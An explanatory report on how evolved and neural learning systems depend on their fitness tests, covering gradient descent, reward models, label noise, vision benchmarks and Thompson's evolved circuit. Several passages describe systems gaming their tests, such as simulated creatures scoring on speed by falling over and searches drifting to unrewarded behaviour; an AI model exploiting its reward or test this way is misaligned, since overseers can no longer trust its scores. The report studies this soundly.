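# Evolved and neural learning systems: why they succeed at perception, and why they depend on their fitness tests

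## Learning systems and the tests that shape them

Evolutionary algorithms and neural networks are two families of computer programs that nobody writes line by line. An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions, changes the copies at random, and keeps those that score best. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. A training procedure gradually adjusts them until the formula's output scores well, for instance by coming close to known answers. Engineers use both when they can recognize a good result but cannot spell out the steps that produce one. *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' popular background to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, compares ordinary software to a recipe. Machine learning works from examples instead, so it can handle tasks too vague for a recipe. Picking out the objects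 in a photograph is the standard example and the best-known success.

In both evolved and neural systems, an automatic measure determines which changes are kept. Researchers call this measure a fitness function, a loss or a reward, depending on the method; this report calls it a *fitness test*. The *intended task* is what the designers wanted the system to do. A system can score well on the fitness test without doing the intended task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated creatures that evolved under a test of ground speed and scored well by growing tall and falling over.

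Neural networks and genetic algorithms both date back decades. Frank Rosenblatt, an American psychologist, introduced the perceptron, a small network that learned to sort inputs into two classes, in the late 1950s. Discouraging theoretical results put many researchers off neural networks at the end of the 1960s, and interest revived only in the 1980s. John Holland published his work on genetic algorithms in 1975. He meant them for studying adaptation in nature, but most later ones do optimization, according to *Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021). The biggest change since then has been in scale. A network that the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982 had 30 nodes and fewer than 500 parameters, while a large language model can have more than a trillion, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences. Today's large models learn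 first from vast amounts of internet data and then pick up skills such as mathematics and coding by trial and error, according to *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

### The evolutionary algorithm

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, and a computer can supply all three. Copying a data structure is replication, changing a few of its elements at random is variation, and a rule about which structures get copied next is selection.

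Vié and colleagues give a small example in which the candidates are strings of three binary digits, the target is 111, and a string's fitness is the number of digits that match the target. The algorithm starts with a random population, such as 010, 101 and 000, and scores the strings 1, 2 and 0. Under roulette-wheel selection, one common scheme, a candidate's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the total fitness, which here is one third, two thirds and zero, so 010 and 101 become the parents. Crossover cuts both strings after the first digit and swaps the tails, which gives 001 and 110. Mutation then flips an occasional digit, and if it flips the last digit of 110, the result is 111. The children form the next generation, and the algorithm repeats scoring, selection and variation until it finds the target or runs out of time.

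The selection step uses only the numbers 1, 2 and 0 and contains no information about why 111 is desirable. A realistic fitness function is longer but has the same role. To breed a walking gait for a legged robot, for example, Lehman and colleagues suggest measuring how far the robot gets before it falls.

Chance also affects the outcome. A weak candidate can become a parent through a lucky draw, and a population can settle on one of two equally good traits at random, an effect biologists call genetic drift.

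### The neural network

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, and adds up the products together with a constant called the bias. With inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −1, and a bias of 1, the sum is 1.5 − 2 + 1 = 0.5. The unit then passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so this unit would output 0.5, or 0 if its bias were 0. Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer can, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

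Training begins with weights that are usually random, so the first outputs are useless. Three steps follow, over and over:

1. Compute the *loss*, a single number for how far the outputs lie from the desired ones.
2. Compute the *gradient*, which lists for every weight how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation works out the whole list in one backward pass through the layers.
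3. Move every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss: new weight = old weight − α × gradient, where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Gradient descent moves one network downhill on the loss landscape, whereas a genetic algorithm spreads a population over the landscape. Gradient descent also needs a loss with a usable slope, while an evolutionary algorithm can use any procedure that returns a score.

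### One problem, two searches

This example has three data points, with inputs 1, 2 and 3 and desired outputs 1, 3 and 7. The model has a single weight w and predicts w × input. The loss is the average squared error. Both searches start from w = 1, where the predictions are 1, 2 and 3. The errors are 0, −1 and −4, and the loss is (0 + 1 + 16)/3 = 5.67.

The gradient is 2/3 times the sum of each error multiplied by its input, which gives (2/3) × (0 − 2 − 12) = −9.33. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the new weight is 1 + 0.05 × 9.33 = 1.47.

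For the evolutionary step, make five copies of the starting weight and add a random number to each.

| Candidate | Change | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.00 | 5.67 |
| Gradient step | +0.47 | 1.47 | 2.33 |
| Mutant 1 | −0.6 | 0.40 | 12.95 |
| Mutant 2 | −0.2 | 0.80 | 7.72 |
| Mutant 3 | +0.1 | 1.10 | 4.78 |
| Mutant 4 | +0.3 | 1.30 | 3.29 |
| Mutant 5 | +0.7 | 1.70 | 1.42 |

Selection keeps mutant 5, which beats the gradient step mostly by luck. Without it, the best mutant would have done worse than the gradient step, and the evolutionary step also had to score five candidates to find its winner. The gradient step is safer, but it can still fail. A learning rate of 0.25 would have overshot to w = 3.33 and raised the loss to 9.30. If continued with sensible settings, either search ends up near w = 2, where the loss is 1. The loss can't go lower because no straight line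 through zero passes through all three points.

Evolution and gradient descent are more closely related than this toy example suggests. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) studied the simplest evolutionary scheme for a network, which mutates all the weights slightly and keeps the mutation only if the loss does not rise. Over a very small distance the loss is close to a straight slope, so the scheme keeps the downhill mutations and discards the uphill ones. For a single weight and mutations with a typical size of σ, the average move is about 0.4σ downhill. They proved that, in the limit of small mutations and averaged over many runs, this scheme follows the same path as a form of gradient descent on the same loss. The proof does not cover populations that exchange material by crossover, but it does show that a search by random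 mutation can follow the gradient of the loss without computing it, and so still depends on the loss function.

### Where the score comes from

In *supervised learning*, the designers supply examples with the right answers attached, such as labeled photographs, and the loss measures how far the system's answers are from the correct ones. The three-point problem above is a minimal example.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more of it, with no right answers to copy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that observes the room temperature and turns the heater on or off. It earns +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it learns roughly the sensible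 rule, which is to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise.

Some tasks have neither known correct answers nor a direct way to measure success. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful reply, though most people can say which of two replies they prefer. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from such choices to give each reply a score, r. Training adjusts the network so that 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) matches the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice.

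The finished reward model then serves as the fitness test for a language model, so there are two searches in a row, and the first produces the score used in the second. Lambert calls reward models proxy objectives. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for something nobody can measure directly.

### Passing the test and learning the task

A low loss on the training examples is little evidence that a program will do well on other inputs. A program that stored the three pairs above and answered 0 to every other input would have a training loss of zero. *Supervised Classification* (2017) says that practitioners still make the major mistake of building a classifier from all the available examples and then estimating its error on those same examples.

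The remedy is a *held-out test*, a set of examples that the designers keep out of training and use afterwards to estimate performance on new data of the same kind. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a random split of two thirds for training and one third for testing as typical, with 90/10 as an option for larger datasets. Ideally, researchers use the test set only once. In practice, they try many models and keep the one that does best on it. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), popular test sets go through tens of thousands of evaluations, and this reuse appears to undermine the statistical guarantee. When researchers use a held-out test to pick the best model, it also becomes a fitness test, though a slower one that involves people.

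Even with honest testing, the data cannot always determine which solution to choose. The formulas x² − x + 1 and 2^x − 1 both fit all three training points perfectly, but for an input of 4 the first gives 13 and the second gives 15. The loss is zero for both, so the choice must depend on something else. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learning system prefer one solution to another when both fit the data equally well. A system that can only build polynomials will never produce 2^x − 1, while one that favors repeated doubling might find it first. Every learning system has an inductive bias, because without one it would have no basis for predicting the output for a new input.

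### How a designer's intention gets in

Intentions enter a learning system by at least four routes.

In supervised learning, the data make up much of the fitness test. The formula for squared error is the same whether a system predicts house prices or tumor sizes, and the labels determine which of these it learns to predict. The choice of examples also matters, since three data points between 1 and 3 don't show what the value at 4 should be.

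The architecture limits what the search can find. For example, a model of the form w × input always predicts 0 for an input of 0. This builds in correct knowledge if the designers are relating distance to time at constant speed, but is otherwise a mistake. In a genetic algorithm, the encoding of candidates sets this limit. Vié and colleagues warn that the encoding, the first population and the fitness function can each bias the search.

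The third route is the starting point. Textbook reinforcement learning starts from random behavior, but training with a reward model starts from a language model that already has most of the finished system's abilities.

The last part is the fitness test, which alone determines, apart from chance, which changes are kept during the search. The data, the architecture and the starting point determine which candidates come up and how easily, but they cannot block a change that improves the score. Suppose the designers of the three-point model had started with w = 1 because they had good reason to think it was right. The first gradient step would still move the weight to 1.47. For their belief to count, they would have to include it in the score, for example by adding a penalty of (14/3) × (w − 1)² to the loss. The loss would then be lowest at w = 1.5, halfway between their value and the one that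 best fits the data.

Developers of language models do the same on a larger scale. Lambert explains that they commonly subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to the original and the less freely it can change to increase its reward.

### Two forms of the claim

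The common remark that a learning system is only as good as its test conflates two claims that need different evidence.

The strong form of the claim is that a system can never be better than its test. That is, its performance on the intended task cannot exceed what the fitness test captures of that task, however long the search runs and whatever the data, architecture and starting point contribute. Because this claim is universal, a single clear counterexample would disprove it. A candidate would be a network that learned from partly wrong labels and then classified more accurately than those labels.

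The weak form holds that *the search does not protect behavior that the test does not reward*. Lambert's thermostat gets its point when the room is near 70°F, however often the heater switches. A rule that switches every few seconds can score the same as one that switches every ten minutes, though the first may wear out the heater. Infrequent switching might still arise by luck, or because an engineer built a delay into the hardware. But the score does not favor it, and if rapid switching keeps the room within the two degrees slightly more often, the search will drift toward rapid switching. Under the weak form, a system can still behave well in ways its test never measured, but that behavior has to come from something other than the score, and the search will give it up whenever doing so raises the score.

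## Why perception suits learning from examples

In 1966 Seymour Papert, a computer scientist at MIT, planned for a group of summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. Their programs would divide a picture into likely objects and background, and later versions would name the objects. Much of the problem took decades to solve, and the programs that solved it learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules.

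It is hard to write rules for recognizing handwritten digits. A first rule for 7 might require a horizontal stroke at the top and a slanted stroke down from its right end. But many people draw a bar through the stem, some add a hook on the left, and a thicker pen or a tilted page changes most of the pixels. Each exception needs another rule, and a rule loose enough to accept every 7 also accepts some 1s. Digits are an easy case, since they are flat and there are only ten of them.

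Asking people for better rules doesn't help much. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that a person can recognize a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how. He noted that the police could draw out some of this knowledge by having a witness choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. The witness can put together a fair likeness but still can't explain how he matches the pictures to his memory.

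In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play checkers or take intelligence tests at an adult level, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined seeing and moving for an immensely long time, while abstract reasoning is recent and people do it slowly and deliberately. The evolutionary part is hard to test, but it would explain why programmers could write down the steps of a checkers strategy and not the steps of seeing.

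### What a label asks of people

Supervised learning only needs people to recognize things, as Polanyi's witness can recognize a face without being able to say how. Someone can label a photograph "cat" in a few seconds without knowing anything about edges or whiskers.

The resulting fitness test takes little effort and is unusually close to the intended task. If the task is to give objects the names that people give them, a person's label is a sample of the correct output. How far a robot walks before it falls is a much looser measure of good walking. Labels also suit gradient descent. A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the usual loss, as with reward models, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct one. Raising that probability from 10% to 11% lowers the loss from 2.30 to 2.21, so training can reward small improvements long before the network's answer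 is right.

Perception isn't perfectly suited to learning from examples. A label doesn't specify which features of the picture justify it, so a network can learn a shortcut, such as identifying a cow by the grass behind it. For some images, the correct answer is also uncertain. Unlike the label "cat" on a photo, a doctor's reading of an eye scan is a proxy, because it is evidence about the patient's disease.

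### Building the structure of images into a network

Even plentiful labels would be of little use if images were arbitrary grids of numbers. A color photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers. Learning in a space with that many dimensions runs into the *curse of dimensionality*. With P examples spread over d dimensions, the distance from a new point to its nearest example shrinks only in proportion to P^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2^d times as many examples.

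*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) applies this to ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. The images vary along an estimated 50 effective dimensions, far fewer than the 150,528 pixel values used to represent each one. Even so, a learner that relied only on closeness to known examples would need more than 10^20 images, and ImageNet has about 10^7. Neural networks still learn from it, so the task must have further structure that they can use.

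Some of that structure is local. Neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, and a sharp difference between them often marks an edge. A pixel in the opposite corner adds little information about them. If the same random shuffle were applied to the pixels of every image in a collection, the pictures would look like noise to a person. But a *fully connected* network, where every unit takes in every pixel, would learn from them as well as before, because nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbors.

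*Convolution* builds locality into the network. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and at each position the network takes a weighted sum of the pixels underneath. For example, a 3 × 3 filter for a grayscale image might have −1 in each cell of the left column, 0 in the middle column and 1 in the right column. Its output is 0 over a uniform patch and 27 over a patch with 0s in the left and middle columns and 9s in the right column. Together, the outputs map where brightness rises from left to right.

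Objects also keep their identity when they move. Because the filter has the same weights everywhere, an edge that shifts 40 pixels to the right still produces 27, but 40 positions further along, and the network doesn't have to relearn the edge at every position. Many designs then apply *pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each small block of the map, so a shift within the block makes no difference. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network to tell stars from moons, and it learned to distinguish them by their positions in the training images. They note that a convolutional network could not have relied on position in this way.

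A convolutional layer can need far fewer weights than a fully connected one. A fully connected layer from a 224 × 224 × 3 image to 1,000 units needs 150,528 × 1,000 weights, or about 150.5 million. A convolutional layer with 64 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3 needs 27 × 64 = 1,728. The layers' outputs differ in size, however, because each filter produces a value at all 50,176 positions. The table separates the effects, leaving out the bias constants and assuming that the network pads the edges of the image.

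| Layer | Outputs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1,000 units | 1,000 | 150.5 million |
| Fully connected, with as many outputs as the filters give | 3.2 million | 483 billion |
| 3 × 3 patches, separate weights at every position | 3.2 million | 86.7 million |
| 3 × 3 patches, same weights at every position | 3.2 million | 1,728 |

With fewer weights, a network has fewer ways to fit the training data by accident. Convolution limits what the search can find, as forcing the line through zero did in the three-point problem, but this limit matches the structure of photographs.

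Objects also consist of parts, and stacked layers can reflect this structure. A unit in the first layer covers 3 × 3 pixels. A second-layer unit that combines 3 × 3 first-layer outputs covers 5 × 5 pixels, a third-layer unit covers 7 × 7, and pooling makes these areas grow much faster. Units near the input come to respond to simple features such as edges, and deeper units to more abstract features such as faces. Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the visual cortex of primates shows a similar progression.

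### Why depth helps

A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, so depth is not strictly necessary. The theoretical case for depth concerns how many units are needed. In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) studied *compositional* functions, which are functions of functions. Their main example has eight inputs and is built from functions that each take only two numbers. Four of these functions combine the inputs in pairs, two combine the four results in pairs, and the last combines the remaining two.

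To approximate a general function of n inputs to within an error ε, a shallow network needs a number of units that grows like ε^(−n/m), where m measures how smooth the function is. If the function is composed of two-input functions, a deep network whose layout matches that composition needs a number that grows like (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m). With m = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the shallow network needs 10,000 units for eight inputs and the deep one needs 70. For sixteen inputs, the shallow network needs 100 million and the deep one needs 150.

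Poggio and colleagues attribute this exponential advantage to locality and stress that weight sharing is not the main reason for it. Locality changes the exponent from n to 2, which matters more as inputs grow. Sharing only divides the count by the number of positions, although it gives the larger reduction in the table above, a factor of about 50,000 compared with about 5,600 for locality.

The result has two gaps. The shallow bound is the best possible for smooth functions in general, but the evidence that shallow networks do badly on compositional functions in particular comes from specific examples. The result also concerns only whether good weights exist, not whether training would find them or how much data that would take. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) extends the theory to data by showing that, for compositional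 functions, the rate at which the error falls with more examples depends on the number of inputs to the largest component, not on the total number of inputs.

Cagnetta and colleagues studied the data question experimentally. They trained networks by gradient descent on the *random hierarchy model*, a family of artificial classification tasks they invented. Each class can appear as any of m combinations of s high-level features. Each of those features can appear as any of m combinations of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The researchers drew all these rules at random. Combinations that stand for the same higher-level feature are called *synonyms*. The network receives only the lowest-level features and has to predict the class.

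With 8 classes, m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, an input has 8 symbols, and there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Deep networks needed roughly

P* = (number of classes) × m^L

examples, which here is 8 × 8^3 = 4,096. A fourth level would raise the number of possible inputs to about 280 trillion and P* only to 32,768. For networks with two layers, the number of examples needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs.

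The formula gives the number of examples a learner needs to find synonyms by counting. Synonyms come from the same higher-level feature, so they appear equally often in each class, while other combinations usually appear at different rates. If v is the number of symbols in the vocabulary, the relative differences to detect are about √(mv/m^L). With P examples, the sampling error in the counts is about √(number of classes × mv/P). The two are equal when P is the number of classes times m^L, and with more examples, the differences exceed the error. Once a network treats synonyms alike, each pair of symbols works as a single symbol, so the input is effectively half as long, and repeating this at every level reduces the input to its class.

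The trained networks appear to do something close to this. When the researchers swapped synonyms in the input, the networks' inner layers stopped reacting to the swaps with about as many training examples as the networks needed to learn the task. The researchers also derived this match mathematically for a simplified network and a single training step.

But when the researchers changed the rules so that every combination was equally common in every class, deep networks did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs. Deep networks trained in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged also needed exponentially many examples. So the method works when small parts of an input correlate with its class and training can change the features to detect that correlation. Photographs plausibly meet the first condition, since a patch that looks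 like an eye makes it more likely that the photograph shows an animal.

The model's fit to real images is less certain, because its rules are random and never ambiguous, while real scenes are not random and can be ambiguous. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, and estimated that learning would take 1,000 to 30,000 examples. Modern networks need about that many. But the researchers chose the numbers of levels and synonyms because they seemed reasonable, so the agreement is only a rough check.

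### The record from 1989 to 2026

Practical evidence for building structure into a network came well before the theory. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network on 7,291 digits from US mail, each scaled to 16 × 16 pixels. It misread 5.0% of 2,007 held-out digits. A fully connected network with one hidden layer and a similar number of free weights (10,690, against 9,760 in the convolutional network) misread 8.1%. Both networks used the same labels and loss, so the difference came from the architecture.

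Recognizing objects in larger photographs required more data and faster hardware. The annual ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories and counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the program's five best guesses. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a convolutional network with 60 million parameters, now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The 2015 winner, a network from Microsoft, had an error rate of 3.57%. The organizers' best-known estimate of human error is 5.1%, but it comes from one practiced annotator, who had to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog. In the following years, researchers also used evolutionary search to design competitive image classifiers and gradient descent to train their weights.

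Recent models have fewer built-in assumptions about images. The vision transformer, which a Google team introduced in 2020, cuts a picture into patches, typically 196 for a 224 × 224 image, and learns from data which patches to relate to one another. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them after training on collections of 14 million to 300 million images. With enough data, a network can learn much of what is built into a convolutional network.

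Learned systems are much worse at some other parts of seeing than at naming the main object in a photograph. Multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, can read charts and answer college-level questions about diagrams. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 2,876 visual questions that three annotators had each answered correctly. The questions covered tasks such as counting, reading distorted text and judging where a figure is looking. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6%, where one correct answer in three tries was enough. It solved 27.5% of the counting questions. In one picture with 106 rings of a certain color, it counted 56, 78 and 121 in its three tries. Another picture had the made-up word "cirto" in a speech bubble, and the model read it all three times as "Grito", Spanish for a shout.

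Progress on some of these tasks is fast. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 28% of the line-tracing questions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 84%. Scores depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. Su and colleagues removed those that current models already handled well, so their figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10.7% of their counting questions but 62.4% of those in PerceptionBench, a different question set, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026).

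The largest gap between people and models appears on tasks that make people look back at the picture several times. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents 85 puzzles, such as following a rope through a tangle or finding small differences between two panels. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about half a minute per puzzle. The best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved only 10.6%, even after a nearly hundredfold increase in spending on its reasoning raised its score from 2.4%. Models missed a larger share of objects as scenes became more crowded, and on tracing tasks they usually lost the path within a step or two. The best system reached 50.6% when allowed to write and run image-processing code. The set is small, and an image generator produced the pictures. The comparison also predates GPT-6 Astra, so the gap may now be narrower.

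Researchers have not settled why these tasks are still hard. *KidVis* (2026), which compares 20 models with children aged six and seven, interprets the gap between models and children as Moravec's paradox in vision. *BabyVision* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a loss of detail, because models lose small differences in curvature when they turn continuous shapes into something like words. The training data may matter too. Web captions name objects far more often than they give the number of rings in a picture or the route of a rope, so the usual fitness tests hardly reward counting or tracing. None of these benchmarks tests that explanation, and Su and colleagues note that finding out whether more data would close the gap would take a training experiment.

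### Networks that outperform their labels

The strong form of the claim about tests implies that a network trained on faulty labels cannot be more accurate than those labels. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, checked this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose true labels are known. They changed a share of the 50,000 training labels to random wrong digits and left the test labels correct. They made these changes only once, before training, so the network could not average out the errors by seeing the same image repeatedly.

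| Wrong training labels | Network's error on the test set |
|---|---|
| None | 1.01% |
| 50% | 2.29% |
| 80% | 8.23% |

In the last row, the labels were right one time in five, and the network was right more than nine times in ten.

Averaging explains most of the network's improvement over its labels. At 80% noise, a picture of a 7 has a 20% chance of being labeled 7 and about a 9% chance of getting each other label. The network minimizes its average loss by outputting those probabilities, and its answer is the most probable class, 7. But each picture has only one label, so the network can average only across different pictures of 7s, which requires treating them as alike. A program that stored every picture with its label would reproduce all the errors. The improvement therefore depends on the network's inductive bias.

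The strong claim is false as it stands, because a network can be more accurate than the labels it is trained on. The test is the whole set of labels, which does favor the right answers on balance, and a network could not have recovered the digits from labels with no information in them. But the stored-pictures program has the same labels and a perfect training score, and it is no more accurate than the labels, so they can't by themselves explain the network's higher accuracy.

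In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept the correctly labeled examples and added up to 100 randomly labeled ones for each. At that ratio, about 10.9% of the labels are right, barely above the 10% expected by chance. A convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy on MNIST, while a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, reached about 40%. With ten random labels for each clean one, a deeper network reached 85% on CIFAR-10. They attribute these results to averaging the gradient over a batch of examples, where the contributions from random labels roughly cancel and those from correct labels add up.

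The network still needed more clean examples as label noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean examples when each was accompanied by ten random labels, and 10,000 when each was accompanied by fifty. For the same amount of data, clean labels always gave better results.

*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain deep networks approach the best possible accuracy as data grows, even when many labels are wrong. The wrong labels must be spread evenly over the other classes and make up less than (K − 1)/K of all labels, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes the limit is 90%, because at that level every label is equally likely whatever the correct class is, and the labels carry no information.

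All of this depends on the errors being unsystematic. Guan and colleagues state this condition explicitly, and Rolnick and colleagues tested how far it can be relaxed. With 20 noisy labels for each clean one, they made some wrong labels more common than others. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one. Past that point, averaging favors the wrong label. If 60% of the 7s with a bar through the stem were labeled 1, the network would get the lowest loss by calling them 1s, and more data of the same kind would only make it do so more reliably.

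Real labels often contain shared errors, because people with the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Guan and colleagues also worked with eye scans of people with diabetes. Two doctors gave the same scan the same grade only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded a scan again repeated the first grade 70.7% of the time. A network that learned to predict the grades of each of 31 doctors separately, and then gave more weight to the reliable ones, did better than one trained on their average opinion. Weighting helps when doctors err in different ways, but if most of them overlook the same early sign, the network will learn to overlook it too, and its mistake will be scored as correct on a held-out test that uses their labels. For their test set, the researchers had three retinal specialists discuss every disagreement until they reached a consensus.

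## What evolutionary search does well

Many designs have no slope for gradient descent to follow. A switch in a circuit is open or closed, and a program with half a line changed usually doesn't run. An evolutionary algorithm can still work on them because it needs only a score. Lehman and colleagues describe how Peter Bentley set out to evolve furniture in the 1990s, after professional designers told him that a computer could not invent even a table. His program combined building blocks into shapes. Shapes scored higher for a flat upper surface, stability under a load and low weight. The results included the usual four-legged table and one with a small, heavy base. One of the tables was built and used for nearly two decades.

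### Thompson's circuit

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Adrian Thompson (1996) describes a circuit he evolved directly on a chip at the University of Sussex. The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid and described each candidate circuit with a string of 1,800 bits, which allows about 10^542 different circuits.

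The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought it couldn't be done. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

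Thompson started with 50 random strings. An automatic test played each circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and scored it by the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. The best circuit passed unchanged into the next generation, and the other 49 places went to offspring produced by crossover and an average of 2.7 bit flips each. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

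For the search to make progress, small improvements have to raise the score. Thompson's earlier experiments failed because they checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, so slight improvements did not count. The measuring equipment also responded a little differently to the two tones, which gave a small positive score to circuits that merely copied their input to their output. The search could not get past them, so Thompson rescaled the readings to give such circuits a score of zero.

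The best circuit of the first generation put out a constant 5 volts and scored slightly above zero because of noise. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that Thompson says would seem absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800, high and low had swapped, which made no difference to the score. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

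To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held cells at constant values and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the circuit's output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding that cell constant badly degraded the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells acted through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* later found that these cells lay on or beside the paths of signals whose exact delays were crucial.

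No one has yet explained how the circuit measures time. It responds to the length of each high pulse, and its output settles within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end, although the later study detected no activity on the chip during the pulse. The circuit did not work in simulation or when the researchers rebuilt it from separate chips. They guessed that a small charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

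The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During evolution, the chip's temperature stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly across that range. At 43°C and at 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones flickered for a small fraction of the time. Lehman and colleagues write that the circuit worked only at the lab's specific temperature conditions, which makes the failure sound more abrupt than it was. When Thompson moved the final population to another region of the same chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population was within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. According to the later study, the circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same type.

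These results fit the weak form of the claim about tests. The temperature varied by ten degrees during the search, so a circuit's score depended partly on how well it tolerated that range, but not on how well it would work on other patches of silicon, because every circuit ran on the same patch. Thompson proposed scoring each candidate on its performance across about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

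He also explained why an engineer would be unlikely to design such a circuit. Engineers divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact so that they can work out what the whole will do. A search that measures the finished circuit doesn't need those restrictions and can use physical effects that nobody has modeled, but people may be unable to explain the result or predict when it will fail.

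### Solutions that fill the search space

*Embodied Evolution* (Watson, Ficici and Pollack, 2002) used eight physical robots that reproduced by passing control settings to one another as they drove around, with no central computer controlling them. In a simple application, the evolved controllers did better than one designed by hand.

The robots had two wheels and two light sensors, and had to reach a light. In a well-known design by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg, each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, so the robot turns toward the light. Lehman and colleagues recount that the evolved robots often reached the light in other ways, some by backing into it and others by spinning in off-center loops. A very large share of the possible settings produces spinning, while only a tiny share produces Braitenberg's design, which needs a delicate balance between slight turns in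 either direction.

Suppose that one setting in a hundred produces successful spinning, one in 100,000 produces successful steering, and both score the same. A random search will find a spinner first 99.9% of the time. Mutation also favors spinning, because the offspring of a solution in a large region usually land in the same region and still work.

Thompson likewise noted that populations like his can drift toward designs that mutations rarely damage, and that this may be why so few of his circuit's cells mattered. If all 100 cells were essential and any change to an essential cell did harm, an average of 2.7 flips per copy would leave only about 7% of copies undamaged. With 32 essential cells, about 42% would be undamaged.

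Spinning was also more robust than steering. It still worked at high motor speeds, where Braitenberg's design could not adjust quickly enough. It was less affected by hardware differences between robots and got stuck in corners less often. This robustness may be connected to the size of its region, because a controller that works across many settings will probably also work when a motor runs slightly fast, which has much the same effect as changing a setting.

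But a solution can tolerate mutations and still be fragile in other ways, as Thompson's circuit may have been. The difference in testing probably mattered too, because the robots exchanged controllers, and a controller that relied on the quirks of one robot would have done badly on another.

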